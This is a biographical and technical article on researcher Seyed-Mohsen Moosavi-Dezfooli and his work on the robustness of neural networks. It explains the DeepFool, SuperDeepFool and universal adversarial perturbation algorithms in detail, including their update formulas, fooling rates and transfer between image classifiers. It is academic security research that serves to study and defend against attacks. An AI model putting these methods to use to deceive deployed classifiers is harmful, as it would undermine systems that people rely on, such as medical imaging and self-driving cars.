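# Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli: career and research on the robustness of neural networks

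## Education, posts and collaborators

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli is a machine learning researcher who studies the robustness of neural networks, or how much an input must change before a network's answer changes. He is known mainly for two pieces of work from his doctoral years at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. *DeepFool* (2015), written with Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard, presented an algorithm that computes very small changes to an image, just enough to make a neural network misclassify it. In 2016, the three of them and Omar Fawzi showed that a single very small change, the same for every image, makes a network misclassify natural images with high probability. They called it a universal adversarial perturbation. He has since worked at ETH Zurich, Imperial College London and Apple.

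### Adversarial examples and robustness

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for every class and picks the highest. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues published a paper on "evasion attacks", in which someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, in a paper that first circulated the same year and appeared at a conference in 2014, found that they could change a neural network's prediction more or less at will by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that the classifier gives a different answer. An algorithm computes the change, although it may look like random noise. In *Introduction To Adversarial Examples*, a lecture at the Weizmann Institute,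 Haim (2021) shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 98.6% confidence. After Haim adds a faint perturbation, scaled by 0.02, the network labels the photograph "airliner" with 99.0% confidence.

To reason about such changes, one can treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, so that a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a point in 196,608 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with a single label, and the surface on which the two highest scores tie is the decision boundary. Write $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label of an image $x$, and $\|r\|_2$ for the length of a perturbation $r$, which mathematicians call its l2 norm. The smallest perturbation that changes the label then has the length

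$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

This minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle, as Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) point out in *SuperDeepFool*. Its length is therefore the distance from the image to the boundary, which is the classifier's robustness at that image. Many researchers instead use the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that l2 is not a very realistic model of an attacker, at least for images, but defend it because its geometry is easy to interpret. Adversarial training is a common way to raise robustness. For each training image, an algorithm looks for the perturbation of limited size that maximizes the model's error, and the training step then adjusts the model to reduce the error on that perturbed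 image. In the usual search, described in *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm moves every pixel value a small step in whichever direction raises the error, trims the total perturbation back to the permitted size, and repeats. Models trained this way resist attacks better, but Khodabandeh and colleagues note that these models struggle to generalize and that keeping accuracy on unperturbed images remains difficult.

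### Tehran and Lausanne

Moosavi-Dezfooli came to this subject from signal processing. According to his Imperial College London staff profile, *Dr Seyed Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli*, he took a B.Sc. in electrical engineering at Tehran Polytechnic (now Amirkabir University of Technology) in 2012 and an M.Sc. in communication systems at EPFL in 2014. The CV at the end of his doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), gives his field in Tehran as telecommunications and lists two courses he worked on there as a teaching assistant, one on probability and statistics and one on signals and systems. It gives his specialization at EPFL as "signals, images and interfaces".

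Martin Vetterli of EPFL and Yvonne-Anne Pignolet of ABB, the Swiss-Swedish engineering company, supervised his master's degree. Pignolet and Dacfey Dzung hosted him for a research internship from February to August at ABB's corporate research centre in Baden-Dättwil, Switzerland. The three wrote *Simultaneous Acoustic Localization of Multiple Smartphones with Euclidean Distance Matrices*. They posted it in December 2015, a month after *DeepFool*, and it appeared at a conference on embedded wireless systems in Graz in February 2016.

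A Euclidean distance matrix is a table of the squared distances between every pair of points in a set. If the table is complete and exact, it fixes the arrangement of the points, except that the whole arrangement can still be shifted, rotated or mirrored. Acoustic localization calculates distances from the time sound takes to travel, so enough measurements between a group of phones can show where the phones lie relative to one another. This paper is the only one in his entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, that has nothing to do with machine learning. Like *DeepFool*, it deals with distances in space, but in three dimensions rather than 196,608.

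He began his doctorate in September 2014 in Frossard's group at EPFL, the Signal Processing Laboratory LTS4. In *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google in Zurich, Frossard (2017) described the group's two main topics as image and video processing and the processing of signals on graphs, such as data from social, traffic or brain networks. The work on robustness grew out of image classification, which was part of the first topic. Moosavi-Dezfooli was also a teaching assistant for courses on digital and audio signal processing.

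In the thesis he first shows how to compute small perturbations, both for single images and for all images at once. He then explains the weakness of networks by the shape of their decision boundaries, and finally trains networks to have less curved boundaries. Patrick Thiran chaired the jury, which included Frossard as thesis director and Bernt Schiele, David Fleet and Andreas Krause as examiners. Fleet had co-authored *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), which the thesis cites. EPFL dates the public presentation to 11 November 2019. The examination came earlier, since Moosavi-Dezfooli thanks the jury for the discussion during it in acknowledgements dated 20 June 2019, and his CV gives May as the end of the doctorate.

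During these years, he was twice a research intern at Apple in Cupertino, once from September to December and once from April to June. He worked in what he calls the Special Project Group, with Oncel Tuzel as his host. With Tuzel and Ashish Shrivastava, he wrote *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, a February 2018 preprint on protecting networks from adversarial perturbations. He also spent a July at the University of California, Los Angeles, visiting Stefano Soatto.

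### Zurich, London and Apple

After his doctorate, he was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich's Institute for Machine Learning from 2019 to 2021. He then became a lecturer (assistant professor) in the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering at Imperial College London. His Imperial profile gives no starting date, but he was supervising a doctoral student there in the autumn of 2023. The profile lists his main interest as reliable and trustworthy machine learning, in particular the robustness of deep networks and their interpretability, meaning whether people can understand how a network reaches its answers.

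The affiliations on his papers are the only evidence of when he moved to Apple. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024), a paper for the 2025 edition of the machine learning conference ICLR, lists his affiliation as Apple, with a footnote saying that he did the work while at Imperial. *Tracing the Roots* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2024) does the same. The two preprints first appeared in October and November 2024, but authors can change an affiliation when they revise a preprint, so those dates do not establish when he moved.

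NeurIPS accepted the *SuperDeepFool* paper on 26 September 2024, according to its first author, Abdollahpoorrostam. A copy dated 8 December 2024 gives Moosavi-Dezfooli's address as "Apple Zürich". He therefore left for Apple between the autumn of 2023 and early December 2024, probably late in that range, because two papers from the last months of that period describe work he had done at Imperial.

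Imperial's website still listed Moosavi-Dezfooli as a lecturer in September 2025, although *LORE*, from May of that year, gives Apple as his only affiliation. The page was most likely out of date, but he could also have been on leave. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026), the most recent of the papers, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in Seoul and also gives his affiliation as Apple. None of these papers gives his job title.

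### Collaborators

Frossard was his closest collaborator for most of this time. He co-authored every paper that dblp lists for Moosavi-Dezfooli up to 2019, except the smartphone paper and the preprint from Apple. They kept publishing together after the doctorate, until 2023. In the acknowledgements, Moosavi-Dezfooli thanks him for detailed comments, patience, and the freedom to choose his own research directions. Frossard also presented the results to other audiences. The Google talk on 19 January 2017 covered adversarial and universal perturbations, half a year before the paper on universal perturbations appeared at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading venue in the field.

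Moosavi-Dezfooli gives his warmest thanks for scientific help to Alhussein Fawzi, with whom he had worked since the beginning of the PhD. He praises Fawzi's depth of knowledge and readiness to challenge him, and questions how much of the thesis would exist without Fawzi's "constant encouragement". Fawzi co-authored seven of the eleven published papers in the CV, including *DeepFool*, the first paper on universal perturbations and the 2019 paper on training for lower curvature. He is first author, which in machine learning usually means the main contributor, on three of the seven: a 2016 paper on perturbations between adversarial and random, a 2017 survey article on the geometry of robustness, and a 2018 study of the shape of the regions into which a network divides its input space. Fawzi seems to deserve credit for a good part of the geometric approach that people now associate with Moosavi-Dezfooli.

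Omar Fawzi joined only for the work on universal perturbations. He co-authored both main papers on them, the one that introduced them in 2016 and the one that explained them geometrically, which appeared at ICLR in 2018. The author lists do not show who contributed which step.

Soatto, the host in Los Angeles, also worked with Moosavi-Dezfooli on two papers, the geometric explanation of universal perturbations and the 2018 study of classification regions. Both first appeared as preprints in May 2017. By then the group had methods for finding perturbations, and both papers belong to its later work on why networks are vulnerable to them.

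### Students

The CV in Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis lists seven students he supervised at EPFL while he was a doctoral student. Four of them each became first author of a paper with him.

| Student | Project | Joint paper by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Can Kanbak | Master's thesis on measuring the adversarial invariance of deep networks | *Geometric Robustness of Deep Networks* (2018) |
| Apostolos Modas | Doctoral project on fast ways to compute sparse perturbations, which alter only a few pixels | *SparseFool* (2019) |
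| Yujia Liu | Master's-level internship on black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers and tries to ask for few of them | *A Geometry-Inspired Decision-Based Attack* (2019) |
| Melika Behjati | Master's-level internship on universal perturbations for classifiers of text | *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019) |
| Eric Bezzam | Master's semester project applying DeepFool to commercial classifiers | None |
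| Zhongqi Shi | Master's semester project on how a network's architecture affects its robustness | None |
| Christos Nikolaou | Bachelor's-level internship on a parallel version of DeepFool for Caffe, a deep learning library | None |

At Imperial he and Pier Luigi Dragotti jointly supervised the PhD of Andreas Floros. Floros had completed a master's in electrical and electronic engineering there in 2022 and worked briefly as a software engineer at Meta before starting the PhD in September 2023. He studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, so their work together took Moosavi-Dezfooli somewhat beyond classifiers. The three continued to publish together after Moosavi-Dezfooli moved to Apple, including the 2026 ICML paper.

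### Awards and public attention

His CV lists three awards, all from his years as a student. Amirkabir University of Technology gave him its prize for the best B.Sc. graduate in electrical engineering. EPFL gave him a research scholarship for the strongest applicants admitted to its faculty of computer and communication sciences, and later a fellowship in the same field. CVPR chose the universal perturbations paper for an oral presentation in 2017 and the study of classification regions for a shorter "spotlight" talk in 2018.

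He gave research talks at the University of Amsterdam, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Google in Zurich, and he returned to Tehran to speak at Sharif University of Technology, the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences and a summer school of the University of Tehran. The BBC and The Verge mentioned his work in April 2017, about three months before the universal perturbations paper was presented at CVPR. The Swiss magazine Republik published an interview with him in June 2018, and Le Monde covered the work in a video in March 2019.

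## DeepFool and universal adversarial perturbations

### How DeepFool works

The smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's predicted class is hard to compute for a neural network, but a one-line formula gives it for a linear classifier. DeepFool applies that formula repeatedly to linear approximations of the network.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the vector $w$ holds one weight for each input value and $b$ is a constant. The decision boundary is the flat surface on which $f(x) = 0$, and $w$ points at a right angle to it. The shortest way to the boundary therefore runs along $w$:

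$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

For $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ at the point $(3, 4)$, the score is $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$. So $r = -\tfrac{20}{25}(3, 4) = (-2.4, -3.2)$, which has length 4. Adding $r$ to the starting point gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is zero.

A network's boundary can curve, so the formula no longer gives the exact answer. Near any one image, though, the network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value. DeepFool computes the gradient and takes the step that the formula would give if this linear function held everywhere. The step may miss the true boundary because the gradient changes along the way, so the algorithm computes a new gradient at the new point and steps again, repeating until the label changes. With two classes, this amounts to Newton's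 method for finding where a function equals zero, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge in *DeepFool*.

With many classes, the algorithm must also decide which boundary to head for. If the image currently has the label $\hat{k}$, then for every other class $k$ it computes the difference in scores, $f'_k = f_k - f_{\hat{k}}$, and the gradient of that difference, $w'_k$. The ratio $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$ estimates the distance to the boundary with class $k$. DeepFool picks the class $l$ with the smallest ratio and takes the step

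$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\,w'_l.$$

DeepFool repeats the whole comparison after each step, so the class it moves toward can change between steps. The steps often end on the boundary itself, where two classes tie, so the algorithm then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across. In the experiments, it needed fewer than three steps.

Because DeepFool always moves the input toward the nearest class, its user cannot choose which wrong answer the network will give. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), most of the other attacks in the library can target a chosen class. DeepFool's user can, however, restrict the form of the perturbation. In his thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli confines the search to combinations of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", a reference to that year's NIPS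 conference in Barcelona, and obtains what he calls a fooling hidden message.

### Size, speed and fine-tuning

The 2015 experiments compared DeepFool with two earlier methods. Szegedy and colleagues had searched for small perturbations by solving a series of optimization problems for each image, which is slow. The fast gradient sign method, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, raising or lowering each one to increase the network's error. The table gives the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, averaged over the test images, with the computing time per image in brackets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

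| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Earlier optimization method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | no result |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | no result |

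DeepFool needed a change of about 0.2% of the image's l2 norm to fool GoogLeNet, roughly one twenty-fifth of what the fast gradient sign method used. The comparison somewhat favored DeepFool because the three researchers gave the fast method one fixed step size per network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, so many images received a larger change than they needed. The fast method also changes every pixel, which makes the perturbation large in l2 norm. When the researchers used the l-infinity norm instead, on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but only by a factor of about two to three. They were often only slightly smaller than those of the older optimization method, and DeepFool's main advantage over that method was speed.

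They then trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through its training data, using only perturbed images and half the previous learning rate. With DeepFool's images, robustness rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network, whose test error fell from 11.5% to 11.2%. With images from the fast gradient sign method, Network in Network's error rose to 21.2%, and robustness sometimes fell.

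Their explanation was that the fast method's perturbations are too large. To check this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and robustness dropped. Handwritten digits show why, since a magnified perturbation can make a "1" actually look like a "7" while the training label is still "1". The hypothesis seems sound, but the gains should be treated with some caution because the researchers measured robustness with DeepFool, which had also produced the training images. A different attack might have found weaknesses it missed.

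### SuperDeepFool

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, as its inventors said from the start. Each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest to the current point, without accounting for the distance from the original image, so the total perturbation can be larger than necessary.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how far DeepFool's perturbations are from minimal. Shrinking a minimal perturbation even slightly should restore the original label. But for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 images, the fooling rate fell sharply only when the researchers shrank DeepFool's perturbations to about 90% of their size. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to the boundary), which is 1 for a minimal perturbation. The cosine was 0.89 for the small LeNet network but only 0.14 for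 ResNet-18, which means the perturbation was about 82 degrees from the normal.

Their correction, SuperDeepFool, adds one step. First DeepFool runs until it reaches a point $\tilde{x}$ with a new label. The algorithm computes the normal $w$ to the boundary there and keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along it:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,$$

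where $x_0$ is the original image. If the perturbation so far is $(2, 1)$ and the normal points along $(1, 0)$, the projection keeps $(2, 0)$ and cuts the length from about 2.24 to 2. The shorter perturbation may no longer change the label. In that case DeepFool starts again from the new point, another projection follows, and so on until a projected point has a new label.

The cosine for ResNet-18 rose from 0.14 to 0.72, still well short of 1. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried fewer DeepFool steps between projections, and several projections in a row, but running DeepFool all the way to the boundary and projecting once worked best. They speculate that repeated projections undo the progress towards the boundary.

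Researchers compare attacks of this kind by the share of images they fool, the median length of the perturbation, and the number of gradients they compute, which does not depend on the hardware. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, DeepFool had a median length of 0.31 and computed an average of 23 gradients per image, while SuperDeepFool had a median of 0.09 with 37 gradients. Three rival attacks, ALMA, FAB and FMN, reached 0.10 but needed 100, 900 and 1,000 gradients. An older and widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner reached 0.21 after more than 80,000 gradients. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, ALMA found smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool, with a median of 1.26 compared with 1.37, but it used 1,000 gradients and SuperDeepFool used 52. DeepFool's median on that network was 5.31, and it failed on about 7% of the images.

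Such attacks are also useful in tests that fix a limit on the size of the perturbation and measure how many images a network still classifies correctly. AutoAttack, a common test of this kind, runs four attacks in turn. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the one that needed the most computation with SuperDeepFool and ran both versions on six robust CIFAR-10 models. The new version was up to three times faster. It found at least as many failures on five of the models but slightly fewer on the sixth, where accuracy under attack was 68.4%, compared with 67.6% for the original.

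They also trained one network on SuperDeepFool's perturbations and another on those of DDN, which also searches for minimal perturbations. When both networks were attacked with SuperDeepFool, the median change needed to fool the SuperDeepFool-trained network was 1.01, compared with 0.73 for the DDN-trained one. The SuperDeepFool-trained network had a similar advantage under three of the other four attacks. With the fourth, FMN, the median was 1.43 for both networks.

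### One perturbation for all images

DeepFool starts afresh for every image. An attacker who uses it needs access to the model and has to do the computation each time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single perturbation $v$, computed once, could do the job for most images. They set two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

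The first keeps the size of $v$, in the chosen norm, below a limit $\xi$. The second requires $v$ to change the label of a natural image, drawn at random from the distribution $\mu$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the target fooling rate.

The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one by one. If adding $v$ already changes an image's label, it moves on. If not, DeepFool computes the smallest extra change that pushes the perturbed image across the decision boundary. The algorithm adds this change to $v$ and, if the sum exceeds the size limit, projects it to the nearest perturbation within the limit. In l2 this shortens $v$ to length $\xi$, and in l-infinity it limits the change to each pixel value to at most $\xi$. A correction for one image can mean that $v$ no longer changes the label of an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes through the set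 and stops when the fooling rate on the set reaches the target.

For the main experiment they used 10,000 training images from ImageNet, about ten per class, and tested the resulting perturbation on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. They limited the perturbation's norm to 2,000 in l2 and 10 in l-infinity, each about 4% of the norm of a typical image. At that size the perturbation is nearly invisible. The last column of the table shows the results of adding one network's l-infinity perturbation to images given to the other five networks.

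| Network | Fooling rate, l2 limit | Fooling rate, l-infinity limit | Fooling rate on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

A random perturbation of the same l2 length changed the label of only 10% of the images on CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between random and universal perturbations to correlations between the decision boundaries near different images. The results on other networks matter most for security, since an attacker could do damage without knowing the model. VGG-19's perturbation changed the label of more than half the images on every network they tried, while GoogLeNet's did not do so on all of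 them. The highest rates were between closely related designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The paper calls the perturbations "doubly universal", across images and across networks, which is fair only with its own qualification, "to some extent".

With only 500 images, one for every two classes, the algorithm produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. Five random orderings of the images produced five perturbations that look alike but are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a network has many universal perturbations. These perturbations also tend to push images towards a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not build this into the algorithm, and they suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

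The existence of many such perturbations may help to explain why training against them achieved little. The researchers computed ten for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining, while the error on unperturbed images rose slightly. After a second round with ten fresh perturbations, the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. After a third, reported on their conference poster, it was 79%.

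### Interviews and press coverage

EPFL interviewed Moosavi-Dezfooli and Alhussein Fawzi about universal perturbations in March 2017 for *When deep learning mistakes a coffee maker for a cobra* (2017). Moosavi-Dezfooli called it "alarming" that one nearly invisible perturbation could make a network fail on "almost all images". That description fits CaffeNet and VGG-F better than the other networks, which were fooled on 78% to 84% of images under the same limit. He said that a two-year-old who has seen five pictures of cats has the concept and ignores small disturbances, whereas a network works through a series of clues without identifying a concept.

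When asked about practical consequences, he first said that hospitals would need foolproof technology, so researchers must understand the limits of existing systems before they can make them more robust and able to give "guaranteed results". He added that the perturbation had been fairly easy to find and that people with bad intentions could also find ways to trick such systems. He wanted more theoretical research on how networks work and on their risks, and noted that the group's code was public.

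Fawzi described networks as black boxes and asked whether people should "just trust them blindly". He was most astonished that the same perturbation worked on many different systems. He also said the group had calculated the smallest possible perturbation. This is not quite right, because according to the paper, the algorithm looks only for one that is small enough.

The press coverage that followed in April was about adversarial attacks in general. Low (2017), in *The Tiny Changes That Can Cause AI To Fail*, reposted Aviva Rutkin's BBC article, which credits unnamed "researchers from France and Switzerland" with making a computer mistake a squirrel for a grey fox and a coffee pot for a macaw. The advice on what to do comes from others, such as Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University, who suggested having people check a system's answers.

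The Verge cited the universal perturbations paper by title, according to the copy of its article at downes.ca. It reported that a perturbation that fools one network 90% of the time might fool another only 50 or 60% of the time. That is a reasonable summary, although the measured rates ranged from 39% to 74%. The article quoted three researchers, Jeff Clune, Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow. The programming site iProgrammer covered the group's work three times, according to the CV in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis. The links in the CV suggest that his 2018 interview with Republik was about looking into the black box and that Le Monde's 2019 video was about how to fool an artificial intelligence.

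In the EPFL interview he discusses reliability and security, and does not mention AI alignment or regulation. His thesis abstract has the same focus. He writes that classifiers used in noisy or hostile environments should come with robustness guarantees, and he names self-driving cars, autonomous robots and medical imaging as areas that could benefit.

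## The geometry of decision boundaries and training for lower curvature

The central idea of Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis is that the shape of the decision boundary explains a network's vulnerability. In the introduction, he notes that some researchers thought networks were vulnerable because they were too simple, almost linear, while others thought they were too complex. DeepFool let him study the question geometrically, since each perturbation it computes leads to a point on the boundary close to a real image, where he could measure how the boundary bends.

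### Between random noise and adversarial perturbations

Networks tolerate a good deal of random noise but almost no adversarial noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise* (2016), studied the cases in between. They drew a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space and looked for the smallest perturbation inside it that changes the label. When $m = d$, this is the ordinary adversarial perturbation, and when $m = 1$, the search can only move along one random line.

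For a flat boundary, the answer follows from a projection. The shortest way to the boundary runs along its normal, and the best direction available in the subspace is the normal's projection onto it. When a vector of length 1 is projected onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace, about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length remains. A step in the best available direction therefore makes only that fraction of the progress, and the perturbation has to be longer by the inverse factor:

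$$\|r_{\mathcal S}\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r\|_2.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. Along one random line the factor is about 388, but in a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions ($m = 1{,}505$) it is only 10. DeepFool's average change for GoogLeNet is 0.19% of an image's length. Ten times that is 1.9%, while 388 times is 74%. An attacker who controls only a random 1% of the directions can therefore still fool the network with a change that is hard to see.

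The estimate is much more precise for large $m$. For a single flat boundary and $m = 1{,}505$, the paper's bounds put the factor between 9.6 and 10.5 with at least 90% probability. For $m = 1$, the same bounds are about 120 and 12,800, so 388 is only a rough estimate.

For curved boundaries, the three researchers had to limit the curvature. At each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls over the whole boundary. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule still holds, up to modest constants, if $\kappa$ times the image's distance from the boundary is less than roughly $0.2\,m/d$. With the exact constants, the smallest ball's radius must be at least about 550 times that distance for $m = 1{,}505$, and more than 800 million times for $m = 1$, which in practice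 requires a flat boundary. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes and ignores the sharp corners where several boundaries meet.

They tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions. On average, the measured factor was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. This ratio varied more from image to image for handwritten digits (standard deviation 0.34 in the smallest subspaces) than for ImageNet photographs (0.06 to 0.08). The published averages do not include $m = 1$.

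The researchers took this close match as a sign that real boundaries are nearly flat. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary rather than measuring $\kappa$ itself, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Except near corners, the boundary looked almost straight in these slices. But each slice contained the normal and one random direction, so the slices would almost always miss strong curvature confined to a few directions.

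### Why one perturbation fools many images

Universal perturbations suggest that such directions exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) first worked out how much a flat boundary could explain, in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (published as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*). If the normals to the boundary near different images all lie close to one subspace of $m$ dimensions, a perturbation along some direction in that subspace changes most labels when its length is of the order of $\sqrt{m}$ times the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, $m$ is 999, so the multiple is about 32, compared with 388 for random noise.

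This result falls short for neural networks in two ways. First, the normals to their decision boundaries spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too large to explain perturbations as small as the ones the group had found. Second, the result concerns a direction that has to be followed forwards for some images and backwards for others, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every image.

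A single perturbation can take many images across the decision boundaries near them if those boundaries bend around the images along the same directions. For an image 1 unit inside a circular boundary of radius 50, for example, the shortest way out is 1 unit long. A step at right angles to that path would never cross a flat boundary, but it crosses the circle after $\sqrt{50^2 - 49^2} \approx 10$ units in either direction.

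The theorem makes this precise. Measure lengths so that every image is 1 unit from the boundary, and suppose there is a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which, for almost every image and most directions, the boundary bends around the image with a curvature of at least $\kappa$. Then there is a single perturbation, of length about

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

that changes the labels of most images. The stronger the shared curvature, the smaller this perturbation is. The proof works by averaging over random vectors in the subspace, so it also suggests a recipe: find the subspace and pick a vector from it at random.

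Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on a LeNet network for CIFAR-10. They took 100 training images, found the nearest boundary point to each, averaged the matrices that describe how the boundary bends at those points, and kept the directions of greatest positive curvature. The boundary curved the same way along these directions for images they had not used. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of the validation images, at a fifth of the length random noise must have to change most labels. That was about as good as the original universal algorithm, which required at least 2,000 images. Moosavi-Dezfooli reported that a subspace built from the normals alone, which ignores curvature, reached at most 65%.

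The thesis adds a test on ImageNet with CaffeNet, where the results were weaker. A perturbation along the single most curved shared direction, computed from 200 images, had a fooling rate of 67.2%, compared with 38% for one computed without curvature and 85.4% for the original algorithm. Moosavi-Dezfooli suspects that the small sample, which he used because of the heavy computation required, explains part of the gap. The paper calls curvature "the governing factor", which fits the CIFAR-10 result. On ImageNet, curvature is clearly important, but other factors may also contribute.

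The shared subspace also explains some earlier findings. A network has many different universal perturbations because the subspace contains many directions, and retraining against ten of them leaves the network vulnerable to the others. Perturbations carry over between networks because the subspaces overlap. The researchers found closely aligned directions for LeNet and Network in Network, and a curved direction computed for CaffeNet was usually curved for VGG-16 too.

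### Classification regions

The 2016 paper relies on flat boundaries and the 2017 paper on curved ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli calls this a "seeming paradox" and resolves it with measurements from the group's study of classification regions, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018). The study computed the curvature of the boundary in every direction near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Curvature was close to zero in most directions but large in a few, which were largely the same from image to image. The boundary is therefore likely to be nearly flat in a randomly chosen direction, but an attack can search for the directions in which it curves.

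To see whether attacks do so, they collected the 200 most curved shared directions, out of 3,072, and measured how much of a perturbation's length remains after projection onto them. The share was 0.25 for random noise, the value expected from $\sqrt{200/3072}$, but 0.64 for adversarial perturbations on LeNet and 0.60 on Network in Network. It was about 0.1 for the difference between two images, so moving from one photograph towards another mostly avoids these directions.

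This last figure is consistent with what they found about the regions themselves. They tested whether a network divides its input space into one connected region per class or into many separate regions around the training images. They took two images with the same label and checked the straight line between them. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint back in by the smallest possible change and repeated the procedure on each half. They did this for 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, 1,000 pairs in which one image belonged to another class, and 1,000 pairs in which one image was random noise. In the last two sets, they first perturbed that image so that the network gave it the same label as its partner.

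They found a path every time, and on average it was only 0.01% longer than the straight line. The regions are not convex, though. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed in it about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not. The method checks closely spaced points along a path and could in principle miss a narrow gap. It also covers only the pairs they sampled, so the result is strong evidence that the regions are not split into separate pieces around images, but it cannot exclude small separate pieces elsewhere. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) names this study as its closest empirical predecessor. It examines the harder question of whether the regions have holes, meaning loops that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region.

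The curvature measurements also led to a way of detecting attacks. Near an ordinary image, the boundary on average bends slightly away from the image, although it bends around the image in a few directions. A minimal adversarial perturbation moves the image just across the boundary, so the average curvature seen from the image has the opposite sign. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, the preprint of the same study, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) estimate the average curvature from a sample of random directions and flag an image if the value is too high, which requires no retraining.

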